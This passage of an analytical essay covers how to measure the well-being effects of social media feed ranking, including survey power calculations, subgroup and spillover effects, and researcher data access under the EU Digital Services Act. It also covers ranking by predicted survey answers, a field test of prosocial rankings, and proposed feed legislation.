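| 0.02 | 39,000 | 390,000 |
| 0.01 | 157,000 | 1.57 million |

Changes to a ranking usually move well-being by less than 0.05 SD, so most experiments are too small to detect the effect. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many survey answers.

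A null result can therefore be weak evidence that a change is harmless. Suppose a change lowers life satisfaction by 0.02 SD, and a company surveys 2,000 people in each group. The survey has only about a 10% chance of producing a significant result. An estimate would have to reach 0.062 SD to be significant, so any significant estimate would be at least three times too large. The evaluator should report the confidence interval, which shows how large a harm is still compatible with the data. With 2,000 people per group, an estimate of exactly zero is compatible with a loss or gain of up to 0.06 SD. With 157,000 per group, that limit falls to 0.007 SD, and the same null result would be good evidence that the average effect is tiny.

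Surveying the same people before the trial as well reduces the number of answers needed. If earlier and later answers correlate at 0.6, adjusting for the earlier ones removes 36% of the variance in the later ones, so about 4,000 answers per group give the same precision as 6,300 without the adjustment.

Narrower questions help more, because a feed can change a specific experience much more than it changes a person's life as a whole. Meta's continuing survey, TRIPS, asked Facebook and Instagram users whether they had experienced things like bullying or misinformation in the past seven days. Such surveys can find harm that software misses, since a message that a classifier rates as harmless may be cruel coming from a particular classmate. Asking how severe an experience was can also reveal changes that a yes-or-no question would miss. In 2020 Instagram compared users who had its recent product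 changes with a holdout group, and found that bullying was no less common but that people reported it as less severe.

### Subgroups and later regret

An average effect of 0.05 SD may be the same for everyone, or it may be 0.5 SD for a tenth of users and zero for the rest. The second case is more serious for the people affected and can be much easier to detect. Detecting the harm within that tenth takes only 63 answers per group, which a trial with 630 answers per group would supply, whereas detecting it in the average across all users takes 6,300 per group.

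However, the evaluator has to know which tenth to examine. Checking 20 subgroups can produce false alarms, just as checking 20 outcomes can. A standard correction is to divide the 5% threshold by 20, which raises the requirement in this example from 630 answers per group to about 1,200. That is still far fewer than 6,300, so it is worth checking a short list of plausible subgroups, such as teenagers or the heaviest users, chosen before the trial. But if the effect is 0.05 SD for everyone, detecting it within one tenth of users would take 63,000 answers per group. A result of no significant effect on teenagers may therefore only mean that few teenagers answered.

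It also helps to look at the people with the most exposure instead of the average user. Cunningham and colleagues cite work on a YouTube recommender that aimed to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users who saw the most of it. If nobody knows who is vulnerable, the evaluator can compare the share of people in each group who give very low answers. A rise in that share suggests that some people are doing much worse, but it doesn't show who they are, because nobody can observe how the same person would have fared in the other group.

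Some harm takes longer to show, so the evaluator can contact the same people again weeks or months later and ask whether they regret a purchase, a piece of advice or the time they spent. The follow-up should include people who have left the service, since they may have the most to regret. It should also cover both randomised groups, because people might have regretted the alternative just as much. Even then, a tenant who never learns that she could have fought her eviction will report no regret, so an expert also needs to check advice about law or health.

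### What randomising individuals leaves out

Cunningham and colleagues note that the long experiments with chronological feeds measured effects only on viewers, not on viewers' friends or the people who make the posts.

If a company gives 1% of users a ranking that demotes angry posts, creators still get almost all of their audience from the old ranking and have little reason to change what they post. If everyone gets the new ranking, creators may post differently, and the effect on viewers could be much larger than the trial suggested. The company can study this by randomising creators as well, for example by changing how widely it shows some creators' angry posts and recording what they publish next.

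Effects on friends can also distort the comparison. Suppose a change makes a user's experience worse by 0.04 SD, and by another 0.06 SD if all her friends get it, because they post less. In a trial that gives the change to a random half of users, half of everyone's friends have it, so everyone loses 0.03 SD because their friends post less. The treated group is down by 0.07 SD and the control group by 0.03 SD. The company measures a loss of 0.04 SD, but launching the change to everyone would lead to a loss of 0.10 SD.

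One remedy is to randomise whole towns or schools, so that most friends end up in the same group. This requires many more people, because people in the same town tend to resemble each other. The sample has to grow by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of people surveyed in each town and ρ is the share of the variation in answers that lies between towns. With 1,000 people per town and ρ = 0.01, the factor is about 11. Detecting 0.05 SD would then take about 69,000 people in 69 towns per group, instead of 6,300 people.

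Effects on a whole society are even harder to detect. If a feed makes national politics more bitter, people who don't use it are affected too, so researchers have no unaffected group in the country for comparison. They can compare countries that got a feature at different times, but countries differ in so many other ways that this evidence will be weaker than evidence from a trial.

### Auditing from outside

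Companies hold most of the data these methods need and decide which results to publish. Outsiders can use software to request records through a platform's research API. But Stravato Emes (2026), in *Why Better Platform Data Won’t Show Regulators What They Need to See*, cites audits in which these APIs left out about half of what users saw on Instagram's Explore feed and a quarter of the videos in TikTok's "For You" feed.

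Browser extensions can record what appears on a volunteer's screen without the platform's cooperation. Several of the studies of Twitter and X used them. An extension can also change the feed, which lets outsiders run a randomised trial. However, volunteers may be unrepresentative of users, and extensions usually can't record what people do in a phone app.

Data donation also covers phones. Under EU data protection law, people can ask a platform for the records it holds on them and share these with researchers. The records are often incomplete. TikTok's were mostly timestamped links, and once a link expires, nobody can tell what the person watched. Stravato Emes adds that even a perfect log of what a system did doesn't show how it affected people. Researchers therefore have to survey the donors too, ideally soon after the logged events.

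The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. In August 2026, the European Commission added the chat assistant ChatGPT to its list of these services, formally as a search engine (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). The list does not include hospital risk scores or lenders' software. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) distinguishes the two routes to data that Article 40 of the Act provides.

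Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act, in force since 2023, covers data that anyone can see on the platform, such as posts and likes. Researchers have to apply to the company for access, and this has often been the problem. In December 2025 the European Commission found that X had accepted only 4.7% of requests and fined it €120 million, partly for this. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to open its public data to a group studying the Hungarian elections. In *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*, Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026) take the ruling to mean that researchers can sue where they are based. *Digital Services Act*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports the Commission's view that qualifying researchers may collect public data automatically without asking the platform.

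Public data can't show who saw a post or how a company's own experiments turned out. For that, researchers need Article 40(4), which took full effect in October 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) gives examples of what they may request, including what individual users saw and the results of tests of new features. The research has to concern "systemic risks", but these include serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. An application goes through four stages:

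1. The researchers look through the catalogue of internal data that each platform must publish. They may also ask for data that it doesn't list.
2. They apply to a national regulator. They have to show that they work for a research organisation and have no commercial interest in the project, that they need the data, and that they can keep it secure.
3. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base, usually Ireland, has 80 working days, or about 16 weeks, to send the platform a formal request or explain its refusal. It can take longer if it gives reasons.
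4. The platform can ask for changes to the request and, if the regulator refuses, propose mediation, which may last up to 40 working days. Commercial secrecy is not an automatic ground for refusal, but it can lead to stricter conditions, such as analysing the data on a secure system.

The process had produced no data by the autumn of 2026. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had approved none by 16 September, according to a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS, which Bruns (2026) reported in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research*. Weller also described the platforms' data catalogues as highly superficial.

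Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe in *If at first you don't succeed* how the Irish regulator rejected their request for TikTok data on paid political content, which failed five of seven criteria. For example, they had not justified the data and time periods well enough, and they could not prove that they were university researchers because their documents were in the wrong language. They now advise applicants to treat the process as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

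Even a successful application can yield only data that exists, so a platform that has never asked its users about sleep will have no answers to provide. The data also comes from the platform itself, and a Commission official quoted in Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS* accepted that researchers will have to cross-check it, for instance against court documents and transparency reports.

The Act also requires independent audits every year. But Scott and Jahangir (2026) note in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that neither the audits nor the companies' own risk assessments address whether users are safe. For now, an outsider will learn more about how a feed affects people's lives by surveying a few thousand volunteers who have installed a browser extension than from either.

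### A plan for one system

Suppose a short-video app has 20 million adult users and ranks videos by predicted watch time. Staff worry that the app keeps people up at night. An evaluation could run as follows.

1. **Benefit.** People should be glad of what they watched and go to bed when they meant to. The main outcome is the number of nights in the past week on which the app kept someone up later than intended. Before collecting any data, the team decides that 0.1 nights a week is the smallest effect worth acting on. Across all users, that would be 2 million late nights a week.
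2. **Proxy.** The team puts this question to 3,000 random users and compares the answers with their watch time. If the heaviest viewers report many more late nights, watch time is a doubtful proxy, though people who can't sleep may simply watch more.
3. **Items.** The app asks a random sample of viewers whether the video they just saw was worth their time, with separate samples for the daytime and for after 11 p.m. If about 60% say yes, 4,200 answers in each sample are enough to detect a gap of 3 percentage points.
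4. **Trial.** For six months, one random group keeps the current feed and another gets a feed with less weight on watch time. If the SD of the main outcome is 2 nights, then 0.1 nights is 0.05 SD, and the team needs 6,300 answers per group. At a response rate of 10%, it has to invite 63,000 people in each.
5. **Subgroups.** The team names two in advance, users under 25 and the tenth of users who watched most after 11 p.m. before the trial. That tenth would supply about 630 answers per group, enough to detect a difference of about 0.3 nights. To find anything smaller, the team would have to send these users extra invitations.
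6. **Regret.** Three months after the trial, the team asks both groups whether they wish they had spent less time on the app, and emails those who have deleted it.

A university group could hold the survey data and publish the plan beforehand, so the company can't drop an unwelcome result. The trial would not show whether creators would make different videos if the whole app changed.

If the second feed reduces late nights by 0.1 or more and people rate its videos just as highly, the current objective is making users lose sleep for no benefit they can report. If the ratings fall as well, the company has to weigh the lost enjoyment against the extra sleep, and users' answers about regret are relevant to that decision. If the estimated difference is zero, the 95% confidence interval will run from about −0.07 to +0.07 nights, which would exclude an average effect of 0.1 among the people who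 answer. The heaviest night-time viewers could still be losing sleep.

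## Using richer measures as the objective

A company that finds a gap between what its ranking formula rewards and what users report in surveys can keep the formula and monitor the survey results, or it can add the results to the formula. Adding them changes what people see, but the system then optimizes the measure that the company had been using as a check.

### Ranking by predicted survey answers

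Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe already used surveys about individual items. Adding such a survey to the ranking takes three steps:

1. The platform asks a random sample of viewers about a post they have just seen, for example whether it was worth their time.
2. Engineers train a model on the answers. It predicts how likely any user is to say "yes" about any post, based on the post's content, the user's history and other people's reactions.
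3. Engineers add this prediction to the ranking formula with its own weight, alongside the predicted likes and replies.

In the invented feed with two posts, A drew more replies and scored 0.45, while B scored 0.15. Suppose the new model predicts a 55% chance that the user will find A worth her time, and a 65% chance for B. If the survey term has weight w, A scores 0.45 + 0.55w and B scores 0.15 + 0.65w. B then ranks first only if w is above 3.

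The weight has to be this large because the predictions are so close together. If 60% of answers are "yes" and predictions correlate with answers at 0.2, a well-calibrated model will mostly predict between 50% and 70%. A better model that predicted 30% for A and 90% for B would need a weight of only 0.5. A company can therefore truthfully say it ranks posts by survey answers even when the survey term hardly changes their order.

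Cunningham and colleagues report two results from internal Facebook documents. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political content partly by how it predicted users would answer a "worth your time" survey question, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. A 2022 analysis examined a model that predicted whether a user would dislike a post, based on signals such as clicks on the small X in its corner. Using these predictions in the ranking raised the survey measures for "worth your time" by 3.3%, "helps to understand political issues" by 3.9% and "leads to useful political discussions" by 4.3%. Viral inflammatory content became 8–10% less common.

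Both results are more convincing because Facebook judged each change by an outcome the new term did not directly predict. A formula that rewards predicted survey answers will almost certainly raise them, which proves little. But the gains in the survey measures were small. If 60% of answers were "yes" before the change, a relative rise of 3.3% would bring that to about 62%. A 15-day test is also too short to show how creators would adapt, and neither result concerns people's lives outside Facebook.

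Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, while others did not. Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence on this.

### Inferring value from one trusted signal

Survey answers are scarce, so *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* proposes inferring value from the behaviour that platforms already record. It treats whether a user values a recommendation as a hidden yes-or-no variable. The designer must choose one behaviour, called the anchor, and assume how it relates to value. For Twitter's notifications, the researchers chose the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value.

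A simplified example shows how one button can help interpret other behavior, such as clicks. Suppose people press the button only on notifications they don't value, and on 2% of those. If they press it on 1.4% of the notifications they click, then 70% of the clicked notifications (1.4 ÷ 2) were unwanted and 30% were valued. But people who click have read the tweet, which may make them more likely to press the button than people who ignored the notification. If they press it on 4% of the unwanted notifications they click, the same 1.4% implies that only 35% of the clicked notifications were unwanted and 65% were valued.

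The researchers found this correction essential when they fitted their model to three days of Twitter data. Without it, the model gave a 0.32 chance that a user who clicked on a notification valued it, lower than the 0.5 they had assumed before seeing any behaviour. The correction raised the chance to 0.65. The corrected model gave 0.84 for following a link, 0.93 for a reply and 0.95 for lingering on the tweet for more than 12 seconds. It also learned to give a long session more weight if the user had opened Twitter from the notification than if she was already in the app. The usual weighted sum can't represent such combinations of behaviours.

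The method depends on three assumptions about the anchor. Value must affect how likely people are to press the button, whatever else they have done. Pressing it must not influence the other behaviours. And once someone has pressed it, knowing whether they clicked first must add no information about value. The researchers also had to guess how many past notifications users had valued. They assumed none of those Twitter had sent at random and half of those its algorithm had chosen. A football fan who likes every match report but wants fewer of them would break the rule that nobody presses the button on something they value.

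The researchers checked whether the results looked plausible but did not compare them with survey answers. The high figure for replies is a doubtful guide to feeds, given the later finding that X users often reply to posts that clash with their values. A man who enjoys arguing with strangers may never press "See less often", so this anchor would count his arguments as valuable even if he regrets them.

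### Letting users choose the weights

A platform can also ask users what they want more of and build the formula from their answers. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, the language model GPT-4o scores each post from 0 to 6 on each of 19 values, such as caring, tradition and wealth. The user sets a weight between −1 and 1 for each value, and the feed ranks posts by the weighted sum. If a post about volunteers restoring a church scores 5 for caring and 4 for tradition, its total is 3 for a user who weights caring at 1 and tradition at −0.5, and 5.25 for a user whose weights are 0.25 and 1.

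The model's scores were reasonably accurate. They differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, compared with 1.07 points between one human rater and the average of the others.

The researchers then tested whether people could recognise the result. In the first study, 141 people compared two versions of their own Twitter feed, one in Twitter's order and the other ranked by a value that mattered to them. They picked the value-ranked feed in 76.1% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. In the second study, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who moved one slider recognised their feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who moved more than one.

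So people can steer a feed with a single value, but they struggle to tell how several values together have changed it. Some of the participants who could move all 19 sliders also said there were too many. Neither study measured whether people were more satisfied with the new feed or whether they would still prefer it after a month.

Most people never use such settings. At most platforms in the workshop, only a few percent of users used ranking controls other than following accounts. The default therefore matters a lot. When Meta showed like counts by default, 0.72% of people hid them, compared with 35% who left them hidden when that was the default. If the two groups were alike, about 34% of people would accept either setting, so the company in effect decides for them.

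Better design can raise these numbers. One platform increased participation as much as tenfold, partly by making controls easier to find. The signals are also useful for users other than the sender, because feedback from negative controls often agrees with survey answers and measures of quality. But people also report or block accounts to make them less visible to others, so some platforms cap the influence of any one user or give each user a trust score.

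### A six-month test on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on real feeds during and after the 2024 US election. A browser extension changed what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X, and the researchers randomly assigned 9,386 users to one of the five rankings or to the platforms' own. One ranking moved posts up for qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and down for insults and outrage. Another added news from 95 credible outlets with varied politics, matched to each user's interests. A third replaced political posts with ones that contradicted stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.

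The main outcome was affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party's supporters than towards the other side's. The researchers also asked about good and bad experiences on the platforms in the previous two weeks.

| Ranking | Change in polarisation | Change in reported experience |
|---|---|---|
| All five combined | −0.027 SD | −0.038 SD |
| Constructive posts up, toxic posts down | −0.042 SD | Not significant |
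| Added news | −0.044 SD | −0.068 SD |
| Posts that challenge stereotypes | Not significant | −0.064 SD |

The combined rankings narrowed the gap in warmth by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, partly because people felt cooler towards their own side. The researchers tested ten main outcomes, so one or two significant results could be due to chance. But estimated polarisation was lower under all five rankings, and an earlier experiment on X had found a similar fall of 2.1 points.

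The experiment detected no effect on well-being, but the researchers designed these rankings for other purposes, mostly to reduce polarisation, so the result does not show that a feed designed to improve well-being would fail. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, while people do most of their scrolling on phones. The effects could be larger if a whole platform used such a ranking and creators adapted to it.

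### What lawmakers have taken up

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) proposes a general standard for feeds, defining long-term user value by people's "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences". The institute considers users' own settings the best evidence, where they exist. Platforms can also use the list of accounts a person follows, survey answers, or predictions based on either settings or surveys. Outside surveys about regret and loss of self-control would then check whether the platform had succeeded. This definition is a desire theory of welfare, restricted to considered desires, so it leaves out anything that is good for people but that they don't want.

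The institute turned its proposals into a draft law for US states, the *Better Feeds Model Bill* (2025). Under the bill, platforms would have to:

- set their default feeds to maximise one or more measures of long-term user value, which can't be engagement
- publish the inputs to each ranking system, and say which quarter each weight falls into by importance
- disclose each year the goals and metrics by which they judge the teams that design the rankings
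- keep a holdout group for at least 12 months, publish how it compares with other users, and pay for an independent audit

A year-long holdout could detect reversals that a two-week test misses. The default rule is easier to satisfy in name only, because each platform chooses its own measures. The bill lets platforms use predictions from survey data and doesn't expressly stop them from using clicks to make those predictions. A platform could therefore choose an undemanding survey question, predict the answers mainly from engagement, and end up with much the same feed as before.

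Legislators in three states introduced versions of the bill in 2026, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Minnesota Lawmakers Introduce State Legislation Modeled on KGI’s Better Algorithmic Feeds Guidelines*. Alabama's version contained selected provisions of the model, while Illinois's followed it in full. The Illinois General Assembly's *Better Social Media Feeds Act* would take effect on 1 January 2027. Minnesota legislators introduced the bill in both chambers on 11 March. As of April, the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4380* (2026) listed no action after 17 March, when another senator added her name.

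States have had more success with laws that restrict particular features or protect only children. Pluribus News' *New toolkit aims to guide state lawmakers in regulating social media feeds* reports that California and New York required chronological feeds by default for minors in 2024. Minnesota passed a law in 2026 that bans infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications in children's accounts from July 2027, according to the legal tracker Ungovr. A regulator can check an app for autoplay in a minute, but needs data, experts and an agreed measure to check whether a feed maximises long-term value.

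### Whether a survey can survive as a target

Survey answers could become a less reliable measure once systems optimize for them, as Goodhart's law predicts for any proxy. Creators can't easily manipulate a random survey, but they can learn what the prediction model scores highly. If touching stories about rescued dogs get high predicted scores, people will stage rescues. New survey answers will correct the model once viewers notice that the stories are fake, but the answers will stay high as long as viewers believe them.

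The company can also game the survey by choosing a question that makes its feed look good. It could partly address this by ranking with answers to one question and judging the result with answers to another that is never used in the formula, preferably one that outsiders choose. The institute's regret surveys could serve this purpose. Even with these precautions, the measure in the formula will probably become less informative over time, so the company would have to keep retraining the model on new answers.

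### Whether people would see less that is new to them

People who get what they say they want may see less that challenges them, as happened in the simulated Twitter feed based on stated preferences. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* suggests limiting how far any user can raise or lower the prevalence of a value in their feed, relative to other users' feeds. Someone could then reduce posts about tradition but not remove them. Another option is bridging, which promotes posts that appeal to people on both sides of a divide.

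The field test shows that adding variety can make people's experience worse. Posts that challenged stereotypes worsened reported experience by 0.064 SD, and added news worsened it by about the same amount. The researchers don't know why, but suggest that such posts may be unpleasant to read or may have displaced posts that people valued. An objective list theorist might accept a worse experience for the sake of knowledge, but the added news did not detectably improve people's knowledge of current events.

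A law could also make feeds blander. Opponents of an earlier Minnesota bill on user preferences argued that unclear definitions would lead platforms to remove anything that might contradict a preference, the Minnesota House of Representatives reported. The bill's sponsor replied that it differed from laws courts had struck down, which does not address that concern. The institute's model bill carries the same risk because it allows damages of at least $5,000 per user for each violation. A platform that broke the rule for a million users could owe $5 billion. Clearer definitions would reduce the risk but would also give platforms less freedom to find measures that suit their users.

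### Who sets the weights, and who pays

A richer objective has to combine outcomes that people value differently. Taken together, the five rankings reduced polarisation by 0.027 SD and worsened experience by 0.038 SD. They were an improvement only if reducing polarisation by one SD is worth more than 1.4 times as much as improving experience by one SD, which cannot be determined from the data.

A weight of 5 on replies in an engagement formula is also a judgement about what to promote. Some choices don't require agreement on the weights. The ranking that moved toxic posts down reduced polarisation about as much as adding news did, without a detectable loss in experience. If those estimates are right, it is a better choice than adding news on almost any weighting of polarisation and experience. For the remaining conflicts, the institute suggests that small groups of users could study the options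 in depth and recommend what a platform should aim for.

Companies may reasonably fear losing money. In the field test, the alternative rankings reduced active time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased it on X by 0.32 minutes. The Facebook reduction adds up to more than two hours per user over a year, on desktop computers alone. The increase on X suggests that some platforms could improve their feeds without reducing the time people spend on them, though the study did not measure revenue.

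If a better feed costs money, a platform acting alone has a reason to abandon it, especially if rivals can win over its users with more tempting content. This is an argument for a law that binds all platforms, but it doesn't justify every such law, since a platform that earns less may also spend less on things users value, such as removing scams.

### A company that manages its users' well-being

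The most troubling objection is that a company that succeeded in optimising well-being would gain power over its users. To raise people's life satisfaction, it would have to learn what makes each of them happy or miserable, and an advertiser or a political campaign could use the same knowledge. It could also raise satisfaction scores by lowering people's expectations, as in Sen's example of the widows who rarely complained about their health. The field test changed how people felt about their political opponents. The participants had agreed to take part, but a platform could do the same to all its users without telling them.

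Defenders can reply that feeds already influence people. Switching on X's algorithm shifted political attitudes to the right, whether or not the company intended it. Ignoring such effects doesn't prevent them, and a company that measures them can at least avoid the worst. This is a good argument for monitoring well-being but a weaker one for optimising it, because a company can look for harm without training a system to change how each person feels.

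The danger also depends on what the platform is trying to change. A teenager can tell whether she gets fewer unwanted messages from strangers, and the platform can reduce them without modelling her moods, but she can't easily check how it tries to make her happier. If a company optimises something broader, letting users choose the goal and turn the feature off would limit its power, and so would keeping the survey data away from the advertising business. None of this protects people who never open the settings, so somebody still has to choose a default for them.
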